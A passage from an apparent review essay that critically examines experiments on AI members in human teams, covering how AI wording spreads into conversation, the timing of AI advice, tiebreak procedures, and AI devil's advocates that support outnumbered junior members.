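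These results bear more directly on the concern about teamwork than word counts do, because belonging and status are part of how people experience a team. But the comparison is complicated by the different numbers of humans in the two kinds of team. Each student has two people to reply to in a team of three students, but only one in a team of two students and an AI. If students in the mixed team split their replies evenly between their teammates, only half would go to a person, so people would respond to each other less even if the AI had no special effect on them. The researchers used scores for individual students, which Graffius considers only a partial solution.

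The survival experiment and *When Machines Join the Moral Circle* (2025) have the same weakness. The 2025 study compared groups of three people with pairs of people who had a supportive or contrarian AI.

A difference in group size could affect how people feel, because talking to one stranger is different from talking to two. It cannot lower ratings of belonging by simple arithmetic. In the rescue experiment, an AI took a person's place, so the results may have little bearing on an AI that joins Ruth and Peter without replacing anyone. Comparing pairs of people with and without an AI would show the effect of adding one, and comparing teams of three people in the same way would show it for a slightly larger group.

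The link between the AI's dominance and how valued people felt could also run in either direction. An AI that talks constantly may make people feel unimportant, or it may fill the silence in teams where people already feel uninvolved. The researchers did not vary how much the AI talked, so they could not separate these explanations. The mixed teams also included only three men, which left little chance of detecting whether the effects differed between men and women.

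Graffius describes no measure of how individual students regarded the AI or how much weight they gave its suggestions. If one student in each team welcomed the AI and the other resented it, an average belonging score would not show which of them felt less valued. The result supports the idea that an AI can harm relationships, but it does not show that differing stances toward the AI caused the harm.

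### Words and attention that come from the AI

An AI can also influence people's conversations when it is silent or no longer there. In *Cognitive Spillover in Human-AI Teams*, Riedl, Savage and Zvelebilova call this spillover and test it in two experiments.

In the first, 97 people each used ChatGPT to write answers to five customer complaints. The researchers randomly assigned each participant a version of the chatbot instructed to favour either warmth and empathy or formal company language. "Sorry" was common in the warm version and "regarding" in the formal one. Participants then talked about the task for around five minutes with an interviewer who did not know which version they had used.

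People who work on the same complaints will use some of the same words anyway. To allow for this, the researchers compared each utterance with the words of the participant's own chatbot and with the chatbot's words to someone who had used the other version. Utterances shared an average of 3.00 words with the participant's own chatbot and 2.79 with the other (*p* = .019), a difference of about one word every five utterances.

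This is good evidence that an AI's wording can carry over into conversation with a person, because participants were randomly assigned to the versions they used. But the effect is small, and the experiment did not involve a team. It measured what participants said but not whether they valued the AI's advice, so it cannot show whether this spillover is related to deference or opposition.

The second experiment did use teams. Sixty-nine people in 20 teams of three or four spent 40 minutes on a video call, trying to work out the rules that made a treasure chest cursed. A voice assistant called the Puzzle Master played recorded messages at fixed times. Its messages were either helpful hints or misleading and irrelevant remarks, and its voice sounded either human or robotic. Five teams worked with each combination. The assistant did not take part in or react to the discussion, so it was closer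 to an adviser than a teammate. Most participants (77%) did not see it as a team member.

The researchers tracked which words teams used for objects in the puzzle. If a team had called the stones "diamonds" and switched to "gems" just after the assistant said "gems", that counted towards spillover. They compared these changes with changes in words for objects the assistant had not just mentioned. The table shows the estimated change in how often teams used the assistant's words for the main rules. The figures in the last three rows are sums of the published coefficients.

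| Assistant | Change in use of its words |
|---|---|
| Helpful, human voice | +15 percentage points |
| Unhelpful, human voice | +11 points |
| Helpful, robotic voice | +6 points |
| Unhelpful, robotic voice | −1 point |

The researchers say that teams with an unhelpful assistant resisted using its words for central parts of the task. These estimates fit that claim better for the robotic voice than for the human one. Teams with an unhelpful assistant adopted more of its words for minor details, such as the symbols on a chest, by about 11 points. The researchers interpret this as influence that people did not notice. It may also reflect convenience, since a team loses nothing by borrowing a name for a symbol, even from a source it does not trust.

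Teams also mentioned an object more often right after the assistant had referred to it. This influence could matter more to Ruth and Peter than a change in vocabulary. If the AI keeps returning to price, Peter has less time to explain why delivery is the real problem, even if neither he nor Ruth agrees with the AI about price.

All 20 teams had an assistant, so the experiment shows how teams responded to particular messages but not how they would have behaved without any AI. Participants rated their trust in the assistant only after the task, when a useless hint or a failed attempt at the puzzle could already have changed their opinion. The researchers cite earlier work suggesting that coordination may suffer when one member adapts to an AI and another resists it, but their own analysis compares types of assistant. It does not compare teams whose members agreed about the assistant with teams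 whose members disagreed.

### Shutting out an unhelpful AI

People may become closer when they reject an AI together. Riedl and colleagues looked for this in teams' pronouns, since frequent use of words like "we" can be a sign of a cohesive group. Teams with an unhelpful robotic assistant seemed the most cohesive, while those with an unhelpful assistant that sounded human rarely said "we" and seemed the least cohesive.

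The explanation in *Cognitive Spillover in Human-AI Teams* is that a robotic voice made it easy for members to treat the assistant as an outsider and unite against it, as groups may do under an outside threat. A human-sounding voice made the assistant seem less like an outsider, so it disrupted the group without giving members a common opponent.

This explanation is plausible but largely inferred from the pronouns. The researchers did not vary whether teams excluded the assistant. They also pooled the pronoun counts from the five teams in each condition, so one talkative team could have had a large effect on the total. Questionnaire answers about shared strategy showed a similar pattern, with less agreement under the unhelpful human voice and more under the unhelpful robotic one. But the published test of those answers gave *F* = 5.5 and *p* = .041, and in an ordinary analysis of variance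 an *F* of that size would give a *p* of about .002.

The word "we" is also an uncertain sign of cohesion in a mixed team. In the survival experiment, first-person plural pronouns made up 5.2% of the AI's words and 2.3% of its teammates', although the AI was the socially detached member. The students used these pronouns about as often with an AI as without one, so this measure showed no change in cohesion among them.

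In the five-week study, students rated after each session how well their team combined ideas, built on them and dealt with disagreements. Teams that found the AI less helpful improved more on this measure over time, with a correlation of 0.64. Nixon and colleagues raise a similar possibility, that students bonded while coping with an annoying teammate. With only 17 teams, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from roughly 0.2 to 0.9. The AI also played one of two roles, depending on the team. Teams whose AI had the less popular role improved more, so the researchers could not separate the effect of disliking the AI from the effect of its role.

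This study did measure students' trust in AI before the work began, but that trust did not predict how helpful they later found their AI teammate or how those ratings changed. Instead, the ratings rose in sessions when the AI contributed more. This supports the earlier evidence that people's responses to an AI depend heavily on the situation. But helpfulness ratings do not measure who had influence, and the study had no teams without an AI for comparison.

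If a shared enemy does bring people together, opposition to the AI does not always harm cohesion. If Ruth and Peter both dismiss the AI, they might get on very well but miss good advice. Their relationship would be at risk if only one of them dismissed it. Researchers who measure only the team's average opinion of the AI cannot tell these cases apart.

### Facts that only one member has

A hidden profile is a group task in which members can find the best answer only by pooling their information. Suppose Ruth, Peter and an AI are choosing between two suppliers. All three have information about supplier B's two advantages. Supplier A has three equally important advantages, but Ruth has information about only the first, Peter only the second and the AI only the third. Each member has two points for B and one for A, so all three initially favour B. Together, they have three points for A and two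 for B, so A is the better choice.

Groups often discuss what everyone already knows and overlook what only one member knows. Hsu (2026) starts from this bias in *The Impact of AI Agents as Participants in Group Decision-Making*, a master's thesis that uses a hidden-profile task, and asks how an AI member could step in without disturbing the team's natural interaction.

Deference and opposition could both prevent the supplier team from finding the answer. If Ruth accepts the AI's initial recommendation of B and never mentions her fact about A, the team sees a tie, with two points for each supplier. If Peter ignores everything the AI writes, the team loses the AI's fact and sees the same tie. The team needs someone to reject the AI's recommendation but use its information. A single measure of how much weight Peter gives the AI would not separate his response to its recommendation from his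 use of its information.

The initial agreement is also misleading, because all three members favour B from the same two facts. An AI that repeats the shared facts at length could make the problem worse by filling the discussion with points everyone already knows. An AI that asks each person what they know about A could help, even without special knowledge of its own.

Hidden profiles would also give researchers a better way to measure uptake. Because researchers know in advance which member has which fact, they can check whether a fact came up, whether anyone else used it and whether it changed the decision, instead of guessing from similar wording whether one member took up another's idea. If they also recorded each person's opinion of the AI beforehand, they could see whether people who distrust it are less likely to use facts that only it provides.

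### From changed talk to worse decisions

A team can have an unpleasant discussion and still make a good decision. Choi and colleagues describe how students in the survival experiment discussed the items but do not compare the quality of the teams' rankings, although the exercise has a correct answer. Graffius notes that the rescue experiment lacked strong measures of decision quality. So neither experiment can show that a drop in responsiveness or belonging made a team perform worse.

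*Measuring Inclusion in Interaction* cites earlier research in which human groups did worse across a range of tasks when a few people dominated the conversation. That finding may not apply to a wordy AI, because it concerned how evenly people took turns, and turns were no more uneven in the teams with an AI. The AI's long messages could still have wasted time, since students had only 20 minutes and the AI probably wrote most of what they had to read. Whether this harmed the rankings would depend on what the messages contained.

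Simulated clinical work provides some evidence of a benefit. Choi and colleagues mention a study of medical teams in which getting information from an AI was associated with generating creative hypotheses. The AI may have given teams useful ideas, or more curious teams may have asked it more questions. The reported link concerns the use of the AI's information, so it does not show what happens when members disagree about whether to use it.

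Riedl and colleagues suggest that studies of performance give mixed results because an AI can help a team in one way and harm it in another. For example, it might give members a common vocabulary while distracting them from a better solution, so the overall score hardly changes. This explanation may be right, but it fits almost any result. To test it, researchers would need to measure vocabulary, attention and performance in the same teams and show that each change had the predicted effect on the score.

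They would also need to separate the AI's ability from people's reactions to it. If all members' errors are independent, replacing a person with an equally accurate AI does not change how often a majority vote is right, so any drop in performance would have to come from how the members behave. A Wizard of Oz study can hold ability constant by having the same hidden expert play an AI in some teams and a human in others. If the expert behaves the same way in both and the teams that believe they have an AI do worse, that belief is a likely cause.

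Even that result would not show that the humans' differing attitudes to the AI were the cause, because everyone in the team might have reacted badly to it. Researchers could test this by asking people for their views on AI before the task and then forming three kinds of team: both humans welcome the AI, both distrust it, or one welcomes it and the other distrusts it. If disagreement is the cause, the divided teams should have the largest gap in influence between the two people and perform worst. If teams of two sceptics perform worst, the more likely problem is that they ignored good advice.

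## Changing when the team hears the AI and how it prepares

A team can rarely pick its members for their attitudes towards AI, but it can decide when they hear the AI's view. Ruth and Peter might each write down their choice of supplier before the AI recommends one, or they might read its recommendation before discussing the choice. The advice is the same either way, but their opinions are better evidence of whether it is right if they formed them before hearing it.

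### Why the order matters

Suppose again that Ruth, Peter and the AI are each right 70% of the time and that their errors are independent. If Ruth writes down her choice before she sees the AI's and the two match, they are right about 84% of the time.

Suppose Ruth sees the AI's choice first and adopts it in a random half of decisions. She then agrees with 85% of its right recommendations and 65% of its wrong ones. When they agree, they are right only about 75% of the time. If she always adopts the AI's choice, they are right 70% of the time, the same as the AI alone.

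Peter cannot tell from Ruth's answer whether she copied it from the AI. If he treats a copied answer as a second opinion, he may abandon a correct view of his own. Copying also makes the AI's mistakes harder to outvote. When the AI is wrong and both colleagues answer independently, there is a 51% chance that at least one of them makes the same mistake and gives it a majority. If Ruth copies the AI half the time, that chance rises to about 76%.

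Ruth can still change her mind after writing down her choice, but the team will know that she did. She may become attached to what she wrote and resist good advice. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) offers some reassurance about individuals. It re-analyses an experiment by Fogliato and colleagues in which some people saw a question and the AI's recommendation together, while others made a prediction first and then revised it. Those who predicted first came closer to the appropriate level of reliance on the AI, contrary to the original researchers' conclusion.

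### The nominal group technique

The nominal group technique is a meeting procedure in which members first judge alone, then talk, then judge alone again.

| Step | What members do | What it should protect |
|---|---|---|
| Silent individual judgement | Write down a choice and reasons before hearing anyone else | Independent opinions |
| Sharing in turn | Present their points one after another, without debate | Information held by quiet members |
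| Discussion | Question and clarify the points | The chance to correct mistakes and learn from colleagues |
| Private vote | Choose or rank the options without showing the others | Freedom to disagree with a majority or a senior colleague |

A team with an AI teammate has to keep the AI's view hidden until everyone has finished the silent step. The AI could then present its points after the humans. A private vote reduces the pressure to fit in, but a team member can still copy the AI.

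The essay-ranking committees followed much the same sequence, but the study had no comparison committees that used a different procedure. Evidence on the separate steps comes mostly from studies of facilitators. Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, identify three reasons groups fail to combine what their members know: too much information to track, unequal participation, and settling on an early favourite. They gave groups of three a hidden-profile task about hiring and built a facilitator that summarised the discussion, prompted quiet members and argued for alternatives. They did not tell it which candidate was best.

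All three members chose the best candidate in 56.5% of groups with a facilitator and 32.6% of groups without one. Because this measure requires unanimity, and facilitated groups were much more likely to be unanimous, some of the improvement may come from persuading a last dissenter. Groups with a shared facilitator also revealed more of the private facts about the best candidate, an average of 2.3 compared with 1.7 in groups without any facilitator. Groups whose members each had a private facilitator revealed 1.9, not significantly more than groups without any facilitator, but they chose correctly just as often as groups with a shared one.

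*Bringing Everyone to the Table* (Alsobay, 2025) reports a less encouraging result from 281 groups choosing a host city for a sporting event. An AI facilitator led members to share more information, but neither human nor AI facilitation significantly improved the decision. Getting everyone to speak may not be enough if members do not work out what their combined facts imply. Neither experiment tested the full nominal group technique or included an AI with a view of its own.

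### Groups that see the AI's answer first

When nobody has committed to an answer, the AI's recommendation can become the group's starting point. In *Are Two Heads Better Than One in AI-Assisted Decision Making?* (Chiang, Lu and colleagues, 2023), online participants predicted whether criminal defendants would reoffend within two years. They saw each defendant's profile alongside a prediction from COMPAS, a commercial risk-assessment tool used in several US states. Ninety-three people decided alone, and 92 groups of two or three discussed each case in a chatroom until everyone in the group agreed.

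| Measure | Individuals | Groups |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer matched the AI's | 60% | 73% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | 53% | 68% |
| Rejected the AI when it was right | 37% | 24% |
| Answered correctly | 55.3% | 57.8% |

Groups followed the AI significantly more often than individuals did, whether it was right or wrong. Groups and individuals did not differ significantly in accuracy. These measures use only the final answer, and even in a pilot without AI advice, people's answers matched the AI's in 42.3% of cases.

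The groups' extra reliance on the AI did little harm because it added about as many correct decisions as wrong ones. If their error rates stayed the same with other AIs, the groups would do better than the individuals whenever the AI was right more than about 54% of the time. COMPAS was right on 56.7% of the cases in the pool. The same reliance could do more harm with an AI that did worse than chance on unfamiliar cases.

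The chats suggest why groups followed the AI more. Some groups began by discussing its prediction, and some members reposted it during the conversation. When members could not agree, they sometimes let the AI decide, though it was only an adviser. The requirement to reach consensus probably encouraged this, because a private vote among three people choosing between two options would always have produced a majority.

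Members of groups that overruled a wrong AI prediction also rated their confidence higher than individuals who did the same (4.09 versus 3.81 out of 5). Chiang and colleagues suggest that groups tend to follow the AI when all their members hold weak, conflicting opinions, and to reject it when one member strongly disagrees.

However, disagreement between members did not always lead to more reliance on the AI. The 13 groups whose members had judged earlier cases in markedly different ways matched the AI 60% of the time, compared with 75% for the other groups. One might expect the opposite if the AI mainly served as a tiebreaker. The researchers warn against reading much into this comparison, which was exploratory and was not about members' attitudes towards AI.

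The comparison between groups and individuals was not perfectly random either, because 22 people assigned to groups worked alone when their groups never formed, and the system removed inactive members from groups. The participants were also strangers with little expertise.

*Better Together?* (2025) is a field experiment on an algorithmic tool for child protection professionals who make decisions in teams. The researchers suggest that deciding in teams may have contributed to the tool's success, but they could not directly compare teams with individuals.

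### Discussing a problem before or after consulting the AI

Natali, Marconi and colleagues found in *Humans in the Group, Computers in the Coop* that an AI misled teams less often than individuals. The researchers gave master's students 19 logic puzzles and a simulated chatbot with prewritten answers, 13 of them right and six wrong.

Everyone first had 60 seconds to answer privately and rate their confidence. Group-first teams then discussed the puzzle for 60 seconds, recorded a team answer, consulted the AI and had another 60 seconds to decide. AI-first teams consulted the AI straight away and had 120 seconds to discuss the puzzle and decide. Participants working alone also had 120 seconds with the AI.

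The study measured technology dominance, the AI's influence on people's decisions, by comparing each person's answer before the AI's advice, the advice, and the final answer. The researchers call over-reliance "automation bias" and under-reliance "conservatism bias". They count these biases only when exactly one of the first answer and the AI's advice was right.

Teams showed significantly less automation bias than individuals, but their conservatism bias did not differ significantly. Group-first teams had less automation bias and more conservatism bias than AI-first teams, so they relied on the AI less overall, but they were not more accurate.

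| Arrangement | Private answers combined | After discussion, before the AI | Final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group first | 50.0% | 57.9% | 75.0% |
| AI first | 57.9% | – | 78.9% |
| Individual with AI | – | – | 69.1% |

The 57.9% figure for group-first teams after discussion is calculated from the published error counts. The AI alone was right 68.4% of the time, and neither kind of team beat it by a statistically significant margin.

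These results do not show that AI-first is the better order. Natali and colleagues list 46 students, 22 working individually and 24 in six teams of four, but their statistics imply seven teams, three AI-first and four group-first. Final accuracy differed between the two orders by less than one puzzle per team. Group-first teams also started lower and gained more, 25 percentage points compared with 21. They had half as long to consider the AI's advice, which could explain why they used less of it.

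The comparison of bias is also flawed because the "before" answer came after discussion for group-first teams but was a confidence-weighted average of private answers for AI-first teams. If an AI-first team started with a wrong answer and one member then talked everyone into the right one, this would count as successful use of the AI's advice even if that member had ignored it.

Natali and colleagues conclude that discussion with peers appears to improve performance the most, but the group-first results do not support this very well. Discussion alone cut errors from 38 to 32, and errors fell by another 41% after the teams consulted the AI. That second stage also included another minute of discussion, so the AI may not account for the whole 41% drop.

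The contrast with Chiang and colleagues fits the idea that answering privately first protects a group. Compared with individuals, Natali and colleagues' teams, who wrote their answers first, were misled less, while the COMPAS groups, who saw the AI first, followed its mistakes more. But the two studies also differed in their tasks, their measures of over-reliance, and whether people met in person or in a chatroom. Every participant in the puzzle study answered privately before hearing the AI, so the effect of that step can't be isolated. The study reports team answers, not which member's view prevailed, so it tests how procedure relates to decisions but not how it relates to members' influence on one another.

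### Early facts and early verdicts

Other experiments favour early AI advice, though for different reasons. *Timing of Algorithmic Advice*, an INSEAD working paper, describes a laboratory experiment in which teams made better predictions when they received advice earlier, because they adopted it more readily. But early advice also led them to work together less on understanding the problem. Such a team could do well while the algorithm was accurate but be less prepared to notice when it failed.

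Yan and Gurkan (2023), in *It Depends on the Timing*, spread the information needed for a decision among team members and had a chatbot share important facts in either the first or second half of the discussion. Teams that received the facts early made better decisions. The researchers suggest the chatbot's contribution encouraged members to share more of their own information. Gurkan and Yan, in *Chatbot Catalysts*, report that teams a chatbot helped early shared more varied information and combined it better. The two papers may draw on the same teams, so they should not count as independent evidence.

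Facts from an AI can affect a team differently from a recommendation. If the AI tells Ruth and Peter early that supplier A delivers faster, they can weigh this against what they already know, but if it tells them that A is the better choice, they may stop looking for reasons to prefer B. A sensible compromise might be to share the AI's facts at the start and its recommendation after everyone has written down a choice. None of these experiments tested that combination, and a selective list of facts could still steer the team.

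In the classroom study *From Individual Prompts to Collective Intelligence* (2026), students reasoned together first and consulted an AI at two set points. The students recognised that timing mattered. The researchers did not compare different timings, but they call for others to do so.

### Keeping the AI's answer out of sight

A team can also combine judgements without showing anyone the AI's answer. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, studied a procedure called the hybrid confirmation tree. One person and an AI each judge a case independently. If they agree, their answer stands; otherwise, a second person decides.

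With two options, the result is the same as a majority vote among two people and an AI, except that the third vote is needed only when the first two disagree. In the supplier example, Peter would have to decide in 42% of cases. Ruth could neither defer to the AI nor oppose it, because she would not know its choice.

Berger and colleagues tested the procedure on ten existing datasets with over 41,000 human judgements, including datasets on skin-cancer diagnoses and deepfake videos. The procedure was 4.45 percentage points more accurate than giving people the AI's advice and letting them decide. The table compares how each approach handled disagreements.

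| When the person and the AI disagreed | Person sees the AI's advice | Second person breaks the tie |
|---|---|---|
| AI was right: final answer was right | 34% | 71% |
| AI was wrong: final answer was right | 80% | 47% |

People who saw the advice tended to keep their first answer, which made them less accurate when the AI was right and more accurate when it was wrong. Tiebreakers, who had not seen the AI's answers, more often reached its correct ones. They also more often repeated its mistakes, because some cases mislead both people and AIs. Keeping judgements separate therefore prevents copying but does not make errors independent. The tiebreaker procedure still performed better overall because the AI was right in 77% of cases.

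The procedure needs people who are reasonably good at the task. Where the AI also explained its advice, the procedure did worse in three of 16 comparisons, all involving fake hotel reviews, which people on their own could barely distinguish from real ones. In Chiang and colleagues' pilot, people were right 47.5% of the time without help. If their errors were independent of the AI's, a tiebreaker would have been right about 51% of the time, less often than the groups were after talking.

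The procedure also fails when each member holds a different part of the answer. In the hidden-profile example, Ruth and the AI would agree on supplier B, the worse choice, and nobody would ask Peter. A team in that position needs a discussion before the final vote.

Berger and colleagues recombined judgements that people had made separately, so they did not observe working teams. They suggest having senior experts, whose time is expensive, break ties. That could improve accuracy, but it would also give them the last word on every disputed case. Junior colleagues might object if seniority were a poor guide to skill.

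### Training and practice

Training, unlike a fixed order, could help members judge when to use the AI's advice. In cross-training, for example, members learn one another's roles. Ruth might learn how Peter checks delivery records, and both might learn which data the AI uses and what it tends to miss. This could help them recognise who is likely to be right on a given question.

Asking people which training they want is a poor way to test whether cross-training improves decisions. Even if novices and experts all preferred to learn one another's roles, their reason might be that the training sounds interesting or would make colleagues appreciate their work. A proper test would randomly assign whole teams to cross-training or to other preparation of equal length, then record each member's judgement before and after the AI speaks.

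Practice with feedback is a simpler kind of preparation. Before the main task, Chiang and colleagues' participants judged eight practice cases with the AI's advice and learned what had happened to each defendant. They also saw a summary of their own accuracy and the AI's. Groups still followed most of the AI's wrong predictions in the main task. Everyone received the same practice, so the experiment cannot show whether groups would have relied on the AI even more without it.

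The choice of practice cases matters too. Natali and colleagues set the AI to answer the first nine puzzles correctly, to build trust, and then six of the remaining ten incorrectly. A team that practised only on the first nine would learn that copying always works. Team members reported more trust in AI after the experiment than before, despite the late mistakes. Useful practice would include the AI's typical failures and show people how to spot them, since disclosing its accuracy made almost no difference in the face experiment.

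Training only some members could also change who has influence within the team. If only Ruth learns how the AI works, Peter may start to rely on her whenever its advice is in doubt. That would be justified if the training made her a better judge of the advice, but if it only made her more confident, the training would widen the imbalance it was supposed to reduce.

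## Using AI to support members who are outnumbered or junior

Writing down a choice before a meeting records a person's opinion but does not make them willing to defend it. Suppose Peter is new to the company, and three senior colleagues prefer supplier A. Peter thinks A delivers too late, but he would be arguing alone against people who will soon review his work. An AI could help him by raising its own objection to supplier A or by passing on his without naming him.

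### Why a lone dissenter stays silent

Psychologists call it compliance when people agree in public but still disagree in private. *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* describes two causes, which often occur together. People comply with those who have power over them to gain rewards or avoid punishment, and they comply with a majority because dissent can isolate them. In both cases, the group misses information that the silent member had.

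Arguing alone is also tiring. *Voice for the Voiceless*, an earlier draft of the same paper, quotes a participant who found it a burden to be the one who had to keep objecting. Another participant tried to persuade senior members without offending them, because those members would decide on an extra payment.

A team member appointed as devil's advocate may argue unconvincingly for a view they do not hold, may become unpopular, and cannot voice an objection that a colleague has kept private. Anonymous notes often fail in small teams because everyone can guess who wrote them. An AI has no standing in the group to lose, and its objection may weaken the majority's influence, as a lone dissenter on a panel of AIs sometimes did in *More Isn't Always Better*.

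### An AI that argues against the majority

In *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) put 48 Korean participants into 12 groups of three seniors and one junior. Each group made two decisions by online chat, one with an AI devil's advocate and one without. They chose an employee to promote to team leader and a company to hire as a contractor. Each decision had a safe option, an ambitious option and a compromise. Seniors had instructions to protect the organisation's stability, and juniors had instructions to prove themselves with an ambitious choice, so the junior would usually start out alone in their view.

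The seniors also had power over the junior's pay. The researchers promised each senior a gift card worth 20,000 won and each junior one worth 15,000 won, plus up to 5,000 won more if the seniors thought the junior had earned it. Everyone received 20,000 won in the end. After about every eight messages, the AI, which ran on GPT-4o, worked out the majority's view and posted a polite counterargument, often as a question.

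| Average rating out of 7 | Seniors without AI | Seniors with AI | Juniors without AI | Juniors with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychological safety | 5.94 | 6.17 | 3.67 | 4.08 |
| Satisfaction with teamwork and the process | 5.50 | 5.84 | 3.92 | 4.68 |
| Satisfaction with the outcome | 5.72 | 6.19 | 4.08 | 4.96 |
| Mental workload | 3.79 | 3.98 | 4.37 | 4.53 |

Seniors and juniors were both significantly more satisfied with the process and the outcome when the AI took part. Neither group felt significantly safer (*p* = .19 for seniors and .62 for juniors), and juniors still felt much less safe than seniors. The experiment had only 12 juniors, so it could easily have missed a moderate improvement in how safe they felt.

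Lee and colleagues' evidence on willingness to speak comes from interviews. One junior was glad not to be the only person with a different opinion, and another thought the AI gave minority opinions a little more power. *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* evidently includes the same 12 groups, because the juniors' average ratings match, and it also measures how much people wrote. The juniors seem to have felt less alone with the AI but not to have spoken up more. They sent about as many messages with it as without it, and the amount they typed did not change significantly.

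The seniors were also more satisfied, even though nobody outnumbered them, so protecting juniors may not be the main way the AI raised satisfaction. It may have made the discussion more interesting. But the later analysis found that satisfaction with the outcome rose significantly more among juniors, which fits the idea that a lone dissenter gains most from an ally.

The juniors rarely got their way. *Voice for the Voiceless* reports the choices of all 24 groups in the larger experiment, combining decisions made with and without AI. The safe option won 79% of the promotion decisions and 83% of the contractor decisions. The juniors' favoured candidate won in about three groups, and their favoured contractor never won. The seniors may have won because they outnumbered the junior three to one, rather than because of their rank. The tasks had no correct answer, so we can't tell whether the juniors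 should have won more often.

### Passing on a junior's objection

*Amplifying Minority Voices* (2025) introduced a system that presents a member's objection as the AI's own. The larger experiment tested it with 96 participants in 24 groups, all of which also made one decision without AI. In 12 groups, the AI posted only its own counterarguments. In the other 12, the junior member could send the AI private messages, which it reworded and posted under its own name at its next turn. If no message was waiting, the AI posted its own counterargument. Only the junior member knew about the private channel, so the senior members had no reason to suspect that any of the AI's messages came from a person.

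Juniors passed on an average of three opinions this way, and their experience was worse than without any AI.

| Juniors' average rating out of 7 | No AI | AI counterarguments | Counterarguments and relay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychological safety | 4.25 | 4.08 | 3.17 |
| Feeling marginalised | 3.46 | 2.92 | 4.42 |
| Influence on the decision | 3.54 | 4.08 | 2.42 |
| Satisfaction with the outcome | 3.83 | 5.08 | 3.25 |

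The table probably understates the fall in juniors' psychological safety, because its "No AI" column averages both halves of the experiment. If the 2025 paper describes the half with counterarguments only, juniors in that half averaged 3.67 without AI, so those in the relay half must have averaged about 4.83. Their rating would then have fallen by about 1.7 points. The researchers estimated a fall of 1.4 points using a statistical model. Seniors felt about equally safe in all three conditions.

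The interviews suggest why the relay backfired. Some seniors ignored the AI because it was an AI, and juniors knew when an ignored message was theirs. One junior had expected an opinion to get more recognition if it came from the AI, and felt intimidated when it did not. Because the AI waited for eight messages, some objections appeared after the discussion had moved on. Juniors also had to follow the chat while deciding what to tell the AI. Some disliked the AI's wording or feared that the seniors would credit it for the juniors' ideas.

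*Voice for the Voiceless* concludes that the AI relay increased juniors' participation, but the evidence is weak. Juniors typed an average of 709 characters with the relay and 578 without AI, a difference that was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The number of messages did not change. The paper treats relayed opinions as part of the junior's contribution, so the message count may include them. If it does, juniors posted about three fewer messages under their own names when they had the relay.

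### What a hidden sender costs

The relay also makes an objection weaker evidence. Suppose Peter picks the better supplier 70% of the time. If he openly prefers supplier B, his opinion multiplies the odds that B is better by 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3. But the relay posts an objection to the majority's choice at every turn, whether or not Peter has sent one, so the appearance of an objection alone does not change the odds. His colleagues can still learn from a new fact or a good argument in the message, but they cannot count the message as another person's preference for B.

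The same is true of any devil's advocate that always argues against the majority, because it would object to supplier A even if A were clearly better. Seniors are therefore right to give no weight to the AI's disagreement itself. If they also ignore a sound argument because an AI made it, that is opposition. The experiment cannot separate these reactions because it did not compare the same message under the junior's name and the AI's. Several participants said they might have paid more attention if they had thought a person wrote the messages.

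The researchers advise against mixing relayed messages with the AI's own unless tests in the intended setting show that this makes members feel safer. They also suggest letting members edit the AI's wording and choose when the message appears. They think the relay could still be useful in organisations that punish dissent severely. The juniors in the experiment risked losing only a few dollars, and someone who could lose their job might value anonymity more.

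### Questioning the AI or the majority

A devil's advocate can also challenge an AI that is already advising the team. In *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate*, Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2024) again had people predict whether defendants would reoffend. The 350 participants worked in 120 groups, which started with three members each. Everyone made a private prediction, saw one from an AI called RiskComp, discussed the case and predicted again. The majority's final prediction became the group's prediction.

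The researchers deliberately trained RiskComp without data on Black defendants who had fewer than ten previous adult crimes. On the cases in the experiment, it was right 37.5% of the time for these defendants and 62.5% of the time for the others. Participants practised only on the kinds of case included in RiskComp's training data, so they had little warning of where it would fail.

Twenty-four groups had no devil's advocate. The rest had one that ran on GPT-3.5 and challenged either RiskComp's prediction or the majority's initial opinion. In some groups it posted only three short criticisms, all at the start. In others it replied in the chat whenever someone argued for the prediction it opposed.

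A devil's advocate may support different members depending on whether it challenges the advisory AI or the majority. Suppose Ruth and one colleague prefer supplier A, while Peter prefers B. If the AI recommends A, the devil's advocate will side with Peter whether it challenges the AI or the majority. If the AI recommends B, a devil's advocate that challenges the majority still supports Peter, but one that challenges the AI argues for A and leaves him more isolated. Challenging the AI therefore helps people who disagree with it, even if they are in the majority.

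Of the four versions of the devil's advocate, only the one that challenged RiskComp throughout the discussion made groups significantly more accurate than those with no devil's advocate (*p* = .047). The gain was 0.135 standard deviations, which on yes-or-no predictions is at most about 7 percentage points, or roughly half an extra correct decision over a group's eight cases. The result would not be significant after a standard correction for comparing four versions with the same control group, which requires a *p* below about .0125.

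No version of the devil's advocate significantly reduced how often groups followed RiskComp's wrong predictions, although Chiang and colleagues treat the higher accuracy as a sign of more appropriate reliance on AI. The gain came mainly from the kinds of case in RiskComp's training data, with no reliable improvement for the defendants excluded from that data. This is weak evidence that a devil's advocate improves reliance overall, and it gives little reason to expect protection when an AI is used on unfamiliar cases.

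Challenging the majority had no significant effect on accuracy or reliance. The researchers suggest that GPT-3.5's arguments were not convincing enough, or that its criticism undermined members' confidence. Groups talked less when an interactive advocate challenged the majority than when it challenged RiskComp. GPT-3.5 is well out of date and a newer model might argue better, but that would not help with people who ignore an argument because it comes from an AI.

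Satisfaction is a poor guide to whether a devil's advocate improves decisions. In Chiang and colleagues' experiment, the most accurate groups also gave their teamwork the lowest ratings. Their members rated the usefulness of their teammates' information at 3.82 out of 5, compared with 4.41 in groups without a devil's advocate. They also wrote about 200 more words, and Chiang and colleagues suspect that the constant argument caused discomfort. In Lee and colleagues' experiment, people were more satisfied, but there was no evidence that they had made better decisions.

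### A devil's advocate that waits for early agreement

Two of these researchers later helped Córdova and colleagues test the facilitator that raised the share of groups choosing the best job candidate. After each message, GPT-5 scored how helpful a summary, a prompt to a quiet member or a counterargument would be. The facilitator acted only if the highest score was above 70 out of 100. Counterarguments scored higher when members agreed quickly without discussing alternatives, whereas Lee and colleagues' AI objected on a fixed schedule.

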